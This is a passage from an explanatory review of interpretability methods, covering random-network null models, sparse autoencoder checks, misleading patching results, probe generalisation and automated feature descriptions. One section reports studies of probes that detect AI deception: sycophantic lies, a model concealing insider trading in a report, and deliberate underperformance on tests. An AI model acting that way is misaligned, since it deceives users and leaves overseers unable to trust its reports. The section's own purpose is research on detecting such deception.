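Using few random networks makes real effects easier to miss, though it doesn't produce more false alarms. It also makes it harder to correct for multiple tests. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 12 needs a p-value of at most about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues ran the test on BERT with 1,000 reviews and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about tone, since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, those on the middle layers did beat those on the random networks, though by much less than they beat guessing.

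A third experiment shows how a null model can help find where a network holds information. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. This time the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first block. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. Probes after the random blocks explained about 38 per cent, and probes on the last layers of the trained model explained clearly more than that. Much of the model's information about location was therefore already in the embeddings, and the later layers preserved it and slightly improved it.

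### Choosing a null model

Each null model removes something different, so each answers a different question.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks | Do the later blocks add to what the embeddings contain? |
| One block reset to random weights | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
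| Shuffled labels | Would the analysis find a result even if the labels had nothing to do with the texts? |
| Rotated activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons or directions? |

The wrong null model can make a result look better than it is. A probe on the random BERT model would still do better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, because shuffling destroys the real link between a review's words and its tone. A researcher might then credit the network for the probe's success. Rotating the activations wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because a linear probe retrained on them can rotate its weights to match, so its accuracy need not change. Rotation is more useful for testing claims that single neurons have meanings.

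A result that beats all five null models may still concern information that the network learned but does not use. The null models only test where the information comes from, so an intervention is needed to find out whether the network uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random networks can also yield SAE features with convincing descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated that feature.

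In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. When every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. A model therefore seems able to score well without learning anything, as long as it treats words consistently.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something of interest in trained networks.

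In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. One version froze the directions used to rebuild the activations at their random starting values. Another let these directions change, but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or above. A third froze the weights that detect features.

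| Test | SAEs with restricted parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These gaps are small enough to cast doubt on the tests, but the restricted SAEs were not entirely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36 per cent of its squared length in new, learned directions. Each version also trained some of the SAE's other weights. The results show that an SAE can do well without freely learned directions, but not that random features are as good as learned ones.

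### Earlier controls for probes

Researchers proposed several controls for probes before randomised networks became a formal test. In 2019, researchers introduced control tasks to check whether a probe is memorising words. They give each word a fixed, arbitrary label, such as 3 for "cat" and 7 for "run", and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If a probe is 97 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 95 per cent accurate on the arbitrary labels, it could have reached most of its accuracy on parts of speech by memorising words. If it is only 60 per cent accurate on the arbitrary labels, memorising is a less likely explanation.

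Other researchers limited the probe's capacity or penalized its complexity, because they were concerned that a large probe could compute a property from raw information in the activations. A simple probe can compute less, but this doesn't eliminate the problem. The BERT probes described above were linear, about as simple as probes get, and they still predicted sentiment from the activations of random networks.

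Amnesic probing, from 2021, tests whether a network uses a property that a probe can read out. Researchers train a linear probe to detect the property, delete the direction it relies on, and repeat with new probes until linear probes fail. They then let the network finish its computation. If the network's predictions stay the same, it probably didn't need the property in that linear form. If they change, the cause is less certain, because the deleted directions may have carried other information too.

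*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes controls like these as statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. On that view, their main limitation is that each addresses one source of error and leaves others in place. Control tasks and simple probes account for what the probe can do by itself, but they do not show whether the network uses what the probe finds.

### When removing a part changes too little or too much

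Ablation and activation patching directly test whether a network uses the information, but both can mislead because the intervention puts the network into a state it might never reach on its own.

When one part of a network is removed, other parts may compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Suppose a component adds 3 points to a model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". When researchers remove it, a later component that normally adds nothing starts to add 2 points. The preference drops by only 1 point, so the removed component appears to matter a third as much as it did in the intact model. The later component contributes only after the removal, whereas in the network with two copies of its input, both copies carry the signal all the time.

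Researchers can hold the later components at their normal values while they remove the first one. This recovers the 3 points, but it measures only the first component's direct contribution and leaves out any effect it has through the later components.

Removal can also exaggerate a part's importance. If an activation normally lies between 5 and 7, setting it to 0 removes its information and also gives later layers a value they never received in training. The output may then fail because of the unfamiliar value rather than the lost information. Replacing the activation with its average avoids the most extreme values, though its combination with other activations may still be unusual.

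### Opening a pathway that is normally inactive

Patching from another real input might seem safer, since the inserted value did occur in the network. The safety disappears when researchers patch only one direction in a layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

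0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x.

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, we can patch along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The source is 4 higher than the base on the first unit and equal to it on the second. Patching splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The experiment appears to succeed completely, but it works by activating the second unit, which is never active in normal use.

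The hidden layer of an MLP block can contain information that can be read out but does not affect the block's output. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' space are disconnected from the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the task where the model should continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". They used distributed alignment search to find a direction encoding which name came first, then patched in its value from prompts with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A negative number means the preference grew.

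| What the researchers patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP block, the learned direction had a large effect even though patching the whole block did not help. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, as in the three-unit network. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a case where the method works.

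### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such results as facts about representations that are spread over many neurons. They argue that natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part.

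Their example is the three-unit network, where the good direction is the third unit alone. This direction has a disconnected part, because changes in the second and third units can cancel out in the output. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction fails the test meant to expose bad ones.

That calculation shortens the remaining direction. If it is rescaled to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. But the bad direction also passes, because this network has only one output and every remaining direction lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish good from bad here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles. They argue that a real model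 has no such simple rotation, because it would have to mix different components.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2, where the patch in the MLP block removed 46.7 per cent of the preference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They count this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a model could lose half its preference by going from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent confidence. That example is more extreme than the experiment, in which GPT-2 favoured the correct name by odds of about 33 to 1 on average. Losing 46.7 per cent of that preference on the logarithmic scale would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component matters if patching it moves the preference halfway.

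The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction trained on one pair only has to produce one answer, so there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts. But the difference between −8 and 46.7 per cent in the first experiment still needs an explanation, whatever people call it.

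### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer one explanation for why patching part of a layer's activations can have a larger effect than patching all of them. They prove that if the activations are split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching everything. If patching everything has an effect of 1 and patching one part has an effect of 3, patching the rest must have an effect of about −2. Patching only the first part leaves out this opposing effect.

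Distributed alignment search tends to find such parts because its usual training objective rewards ever larger effects. In one example, patching a single learned direction just before the output of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved its verdict on a film review three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, to match the effect of the full replacement. Across the models and tasks they tested at that location, the learned effect came within 7.2 per cent of this target in three-quarters of cases.

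They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside the effect of patching any learned direction. This takes little compute and would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2. But it would also have flagged the direction in the residual stream, which scored 140.7 per cent against 123.6 for the whole state, so a larger effect than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The check would also have missed the bad direction in the three-unit network, where patching that direction and patching the whole layer both give 5.

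### How often hidden pathways matter

Unnatural activations are common in these experiments. If the normal activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and measure such shifts for three common methods, including SAE reconstructions and distributed alignment search. They stress that many shifts are harmless, for example when later layers ignore the direction of the shift. Others activate hidden pathways. Whether that matters depends on the claim, since someone who only wants to control the output may not mind which pathway produces it.

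In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out which shifts are harmful. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. After an intervention succeeded, the researchers switched the pathways off to see whether the success depended on them.

Distributed alignment search readily found the planted pathways. When it ran on altered models whose pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways. Measuring how far the patched activations were from natural ones didn't expose these cases. Two common distance measures did worse than chance on this task, because the misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than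 the sound ones were.

In their own test, Liu and Chen look at later layers instead. They force each neuron in those layers back into the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's decision disappears. The test worked well for pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

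In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, matching verbs to their subjects, the figure was about 30 per cent when the researchers barred the search from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. The low figures give some support to doubts that hidden pathways are a common problem, but the test can miss pathways that keep each neuron in range. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected less trouble than inside MLP blocks.

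## Whether an interpretation holds for new inputs and other models

An intervention shows how one network behaves on the inputs that researchers tried. People who rely on an interpretation usually want to know more, such as whether it holds for new inputs or other models.

Researchers may want an interpretation to hold for new inputs of the same kind, such as another 200 sentences from the template that produced the first 200. This is the easiest to check, since they can set some examples aside or resample them, as in the circuit searches described earlier. They may also want it to hold for inputs that differ systematically from the tested ones in wording, topic or purpose. A confidence interval from the original sample doesn't cover these, and merely rephrasing prompts can change the circuit that a search finds. Or they may want it to hold for another network with a different random seed,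 size, architecture or amount of training, where it can fail even on the same inputs.

### Agreement on every tested input

Suppose a neuron's activation on a set of film reviews is always twice the number of positive words, w. Every positive word in these reviews happens to come with an exclamation mark, so the number of exclamation marks, e, always equals w. One researcher concludes that the neuron computes 2w, and another that it computes w + e.

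| Review | w | e | Prediction of 2w | Prediction of w + e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tested | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Calm praise, untested | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Angry complaint, untested | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The formula 2w + k(e − w) fits the tested reviews for any value of k. The two researchers have chosen k = 0 and k = 1, but k = 100 fits just as well and predicts an activation of 400 for the angry complaint. More reviews of the original kind would not narrow the choice, because e − w is 0 in all of them. The formula gives the complaint an activation of 4k, so measuring that activation would determine k, but only if the true rule has this form.

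### Predicting what 270 networks do with unfamiliar strings

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. They deliberately used training data that two rules fit equally well. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

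| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Role in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | familiar |
| `((()` | false | false | familiar |
| `())(` | true | false | unfamiliar |

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, their random seeds and their weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. But on 1,000 unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, which is close to what the nested rule requires.

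Another 18 models, all with a single layer and no weight decay, accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket. They cannot have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early in training. If so, a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine a model's output on unfamiliar ones.

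The researchers then tried to predict each network's behaviour from its attention on familiar strings alone. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of the unfamiliar strings had no such head.

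For a stricter test, Li and colleagues made predictions about networks they had held back. They scored the predictions by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen nested-rule network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. When they split the networks at random, predictions based on the presence of a head scored 0.85, and those based on training settings such as depth and weight decay scored 0.95. When they held back every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, predictions from the settings fell to 0.54, while those from the head fell only to 0.73. Looking inside a network was therefore most useful when there was no record of how networks with the same settings had behaved.

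Some of the heads whose presence predicted the nested rule worked against it. The researchers removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that consistently picked out the offending positions then rejected unfamiliar strings less often, as expected. Networks with another type of head, whose focus depends on how the string ends, rejected them more often.

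The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation may be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, which leaves little variation to compare. But a researcher who had run the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

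Results from a second task were weaker. Seventy-nine language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Of the models with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary, 76 per cent moved the correct verb in such sentences. The published figures imply a rate of about 67 per cent across all 79 models, so the presence of such a head is only modestly informative. Removing these heads had almost no effect.

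Both tasks are artificial, and the approach needs many networks trained on the same task. Causal evidence did better in a study by Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether language models would answer correctly in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, predictions based on internal variables with a distinctive causal role were better than those based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

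### Probes for truth and deception

Probes for dishonesty have the same problem in practice, because nobody can collect examples of every kind of lie in advance. Even adding the word "not" can make a truth probe fail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on similar statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they consistently labelled true statements false and false ones true.

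A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would do this, because the negated sentence is true when they don't. The probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence. Accuracy on the original statements alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of inputs on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

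A single probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. The activations therefore contained a direction that worked for every kind, but training on one kind of truth had not found it. This result is less useful for detecting a kind of lie that isn't in the training data. It also doesn't show that the model uses the general direction. Pushing activations along that direction made the model's answers slightly worse, whereas pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

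The results also depended on the model's stage of training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds and tested on sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.74 on the same model before it was trained to act as an assistant, and 0.62 afterwards. Ying and colleagues suggest that this later training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods. Researchers may therefore need to recheck a probe after every further round of training.

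Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a remedy that needs no examples of the new lies. They trained a probe on a smaller Llama model playing deceptive characters. The probe scored 0.71 on a model concealing insider trading in a report and 0.61 on a model deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A probe trained directly on sandbagging scored 0.87, so the model's activations did contain information that the first probe missed.

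Their method starts from the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most. A language model reads the examples at each extreme of a direction, describes the contrast between them and rates how likely that contrast is to apply elsewhere. The probe then uses only the 19 directions with the top rating. This raised its score on the insider-trading reports from 0.71 to 0.88, but on sandbagging only from 0.61 to 0.66. Choosing directions with the help of labelled examples of the new lies gave scores of 0.93 and 0.83, respectively. So some directions do carry over, but choosing them by their descriptions is not yet reliable.

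### From text to images

Some interpretations have held up on inputs very unlike those used to find them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained the SAEs only on text, but a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of it. Other features responded to the same idea in several languages.

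This is good evidence against the narrowest interpretations of those features, since a feature that tracked only the words "Golden Gate" should not respond to a photograph. But Claude can process images, so the change from text to images was greater for the SAE than for the model. Templeton and colleagues also chose their main examples because they were straightforward to interpret, so those examples are a poor guide to how often features carry over to new kinds of input.

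Later work on other models tentatively supports the same conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) applied a text-trained SAE to a model that handles both text and images, and reports promising but preliminary results from using the SAE's features to classify photographs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the strongest features for images of an object with those for text about it, and found that they overlapped for most of the classes examined. The paper calls this experiment exploratory. *Line of Sight* (2025) trains on paired images and captions from the start, because SAE features depend on their training data and text alone might miss features specific to images.

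### What would count as the same mechanism in another network

To compare findings across networks, researchers must decide what should match. If head 1 in layer 3 of one model attends to the previous token, they have no reason to expect head 1 in another model to do the same, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five dimensions along which findings might match.

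| Dimension | Question about two networks |
|---|---|
| Functional | Does some part of each network do the same job? |
| Positional | Are those parts in similar places, such as the middle layers? |
| Developmental | Do they appear at a similar point in training? |
| Relational | Do they interact with other parts in similar ways? |
| Configurational | Do they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations? |

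Trott thinks a functional match is probably the only kind of match necessary for calling two circuits the same. Other kinds of match make the claim more specific, and finding several of them gives more reason to think the circuits are alike.

To test the framework, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random seeds for each size. Each head's score was the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it. At every size, the highest score began to rise after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, it started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The heads' position was less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

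The scores during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will be strongly correlated. Trott also studied a very simple kind of head and measured only where it attends, not what it contributes to the model's predictions. But *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a more complex ability, working out the meaning of ambiguous words. This ability developed in much the same way across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, but the layer with the most important heads varied.

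A claim about which layer performs the computation may therefore fail on the next seed, while a claim about what the heads do and when they appear still holds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that if an algorithm stays the same across networks while its components change, the algorithm may be the right level at which to explain the behaviour. They also give the example of SAE features that vary with the seed but span a reproducible space.

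One objection to Trott's project is that automated tools could soon analyse every new model from scratch, so researchers would not need to extrapolate from earlier models. Trott replies that researchers would then have a vast collection of separate findings and would still need terms for how those findings resemble one another.

Some findings have transferred between models after a translation step. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a learned mapping from circuits in smaller Llama 3 models to circuits in larger ones. On a subtraction task, the predicted circuits were about as faithful as those found directly in the larger models. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, after each model's activations were converted to a common format.

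### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, ICLR 2026) presents a test for whether networks share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what that interpretation is. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test creates a sample of them by altering parts of each network outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.

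In each round, the test takes two variants of network A and one of network B, and checks whether A's two variants are closer to each other than to B's variant. It then repeats the comparison with two variants of B and one of A. The distance between two variants depends on how accurately a linear function can convert the activations of one into those of the other.

If A and B share an interpretation, their variants should be interchangeable, and two variants of the same network should be the closer pair only about half the time. Let n be the number of rounds and s the number of comparisons, out of 2n, in which they are the closer pair. The score is

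congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With 100 rounds, s = 100 gives a congruity of 1, s = 190 gives 0.1, and s = 200 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose workings they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, turned them into transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected broad similarities between programs.

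They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that the circuits were consistent within each family but differed between the two. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If the test is right, someone who wants to understand how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model does this task could study the 160-million-parameter one instead.

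The test avoids interpreting the networks but still needs a circuit for each one to identify which parts can be safely altered. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took the circuits from the earlier studies. If several circuits fit the same network, the result could depend on which one the researcher starts from. The mathematical guarantees also weaken when an interpretation is so broad that very different networks fit it. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and it is unclear why.

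### Which evidence supports which claim

According to Joshi and colleagues, many interpretations fail to generalise because of the mismatch described earlier, in which the evidence is about a different question from the claim. They sort questions using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which adds a third kind of question to the two in their example of refusals.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
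|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusals? | Probes |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Ablation, activation patching |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if the activations had been different? | A causal model that specifies what stays fixed |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't by itself support a claim on a higher rung. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 answers into refusals, or turned 40 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers. Both cases produce the same average, so we can't infer from the average what would have happened on a given prompt.

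Researchers can run the same prompt again and change only the activation, while doctors cannot treat the same patient again under identical conditions. This makes counterfactual questions easier to answer. Researchers still have to decide what to hold fixed, such as later components that would otherwise compensate for the change, and the answer can depend on that decision.

At each rung, it is also uncertain whether a result carries over to other inputs, a question known in causal inference as transportability. Suppose an intervention makes a model refuse 80 per cent of openly harmful requests but only 20 per cent of disguised ones. If 90 per cent of the test prompts are open requests, the overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent. If only 30 per cent of real requests are open, it falls to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 per cent. A researcher can calculate the new rate in advance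 if only the mix of requests changes, but not if real use includes a type of request absent from the tests, because the refusal rate for that type is unknown.

Pragmatists judge an interpretation by its usefulness. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. For example, both formulas for the film-review neuron would pass any practical test that used the original reviews.

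The bracket networks are harder to fit into this picture, because an association predicted behaviour on unfamiliar strings, while the effect of an intervention on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on unfamiliar ones. This doesn't contradict the ladder, since Li and colleagues claimed only that certain heads and the nested rule tend to occur together. But it does mean that stronger causal evidence about familiar inputs can't replace tests on unfamiliar ones.

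To estimate how often papers claim more than their evidence supports, Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. By the main count, 53.5 per cent of the claims were worded in a way that could suggest a higher rung than the method had reached. The figure is rough, and an automated rerun with the same language model gave 41.9 per cent. The coding rules also placed verbs such as "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use them loosely. Joshi and colleagues therefore caution that the count measures how papers are worded, not how many of their findings are wrong.

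## Whether feature descriptions and their scores can be trusted

Researchers usually summarise a feature in a short phrase, such as "mentions of coffee". This description is a prediction about which texts activate the feature, including texts nobody has looked at. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models now write most descriptions and other language models score them.

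### From activating texts to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used version of the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 short passages with the activating tokens highlighted and asked what the passages had in common. A scorer, also a language model, then received the description without the activations and tried to predict them. This scoring is commonly done in one of three ways.

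In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Suppose the real activations on "She drank black coffee slowly" are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 0. If the scorer wrongly predicts some activation on "drank" and gives 0, 4, 0, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.875.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the software marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they fit the description. A description that names the right words but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

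As an example of detection, suppose a feature is active on any word containing "coff", but its description is "references to coffee".

| Passage | Is the feature active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Two coffees, please." | yes | yes |
| "The coffee was cold." | yes | yes |
| "They lowered the coffin." | yes | no |
| "He ordered an espresso." | no | yes |
| "The train was late." | no | no |
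| "Interest rates rose again." | no | no |

The scorer correctly classifies two of the three active passages and two of the three inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares, so the score is 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. The score depends on which passages the test includes. If a third sentence about coffee had replaced the one about the coffin, and a sentence about the weather had replaced the one about espresso, the same description would have scored 1.

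### Patterns in random directions

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead people. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the ten sentences in each of four collections that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT's last layer. They did the same for random directions, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were chosen for high activation or at random.

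| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| By chance | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found few patterns in the randomly drawn sets, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same region and resemble one another.

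The pattern also depended on which collection the sentences came from. For one neuron, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of particular songs, the top sentences from a Wikipedia collection began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects. Each collection occupies its own part of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different region in each collection. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

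The samples were small, and a random direction may be meaningful, since a rotation can spread a network's features over any set of directions. But if neurons and random directions yield patterns equally often, finding a pattern in a neuron is not evidence that the neuron is a special unit. The researchers recommend testing a description on several datasets, which would have ruled out "questions about songs".

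### Coffee, coffins and a hundred kinds of plural noun

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, whose features come with machine-written descriptions. The "coff" feature that the title alludes to is real. Some descriptions matched their features well. A feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Other descriptions were wrong or badly incomplete.

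| Description | What activates the feature |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "exposure" in any sense, including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" by itself |
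| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | about 97 per cent of all tokens |

A narrow sample could produce most of these errors. If the describing model is given only passages about coffee, nothing in them would lead it to mention the letters. The error about the climate feature is harder to explain this way, because a feature that is nearly always active should have appeared in passages on many topics.

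Ronge and colleagues picked these examples to show that such failures exist, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the failures are. They argue that a method meant for safety-critical uses should not have failures that are this easy to find.

A description can also be correct but fit too many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (Jordan F., 2026) reanalysed 722 features that people had described by hand. Of these, 82.1 per cent had exactly the same description as at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". Some repetition is reasonable, since these came from 18 layers and the model may need to track plurals in several of them. But someone who wants to switch off the model's handling of plurals could not tell from the label which of the 101 features to choose.

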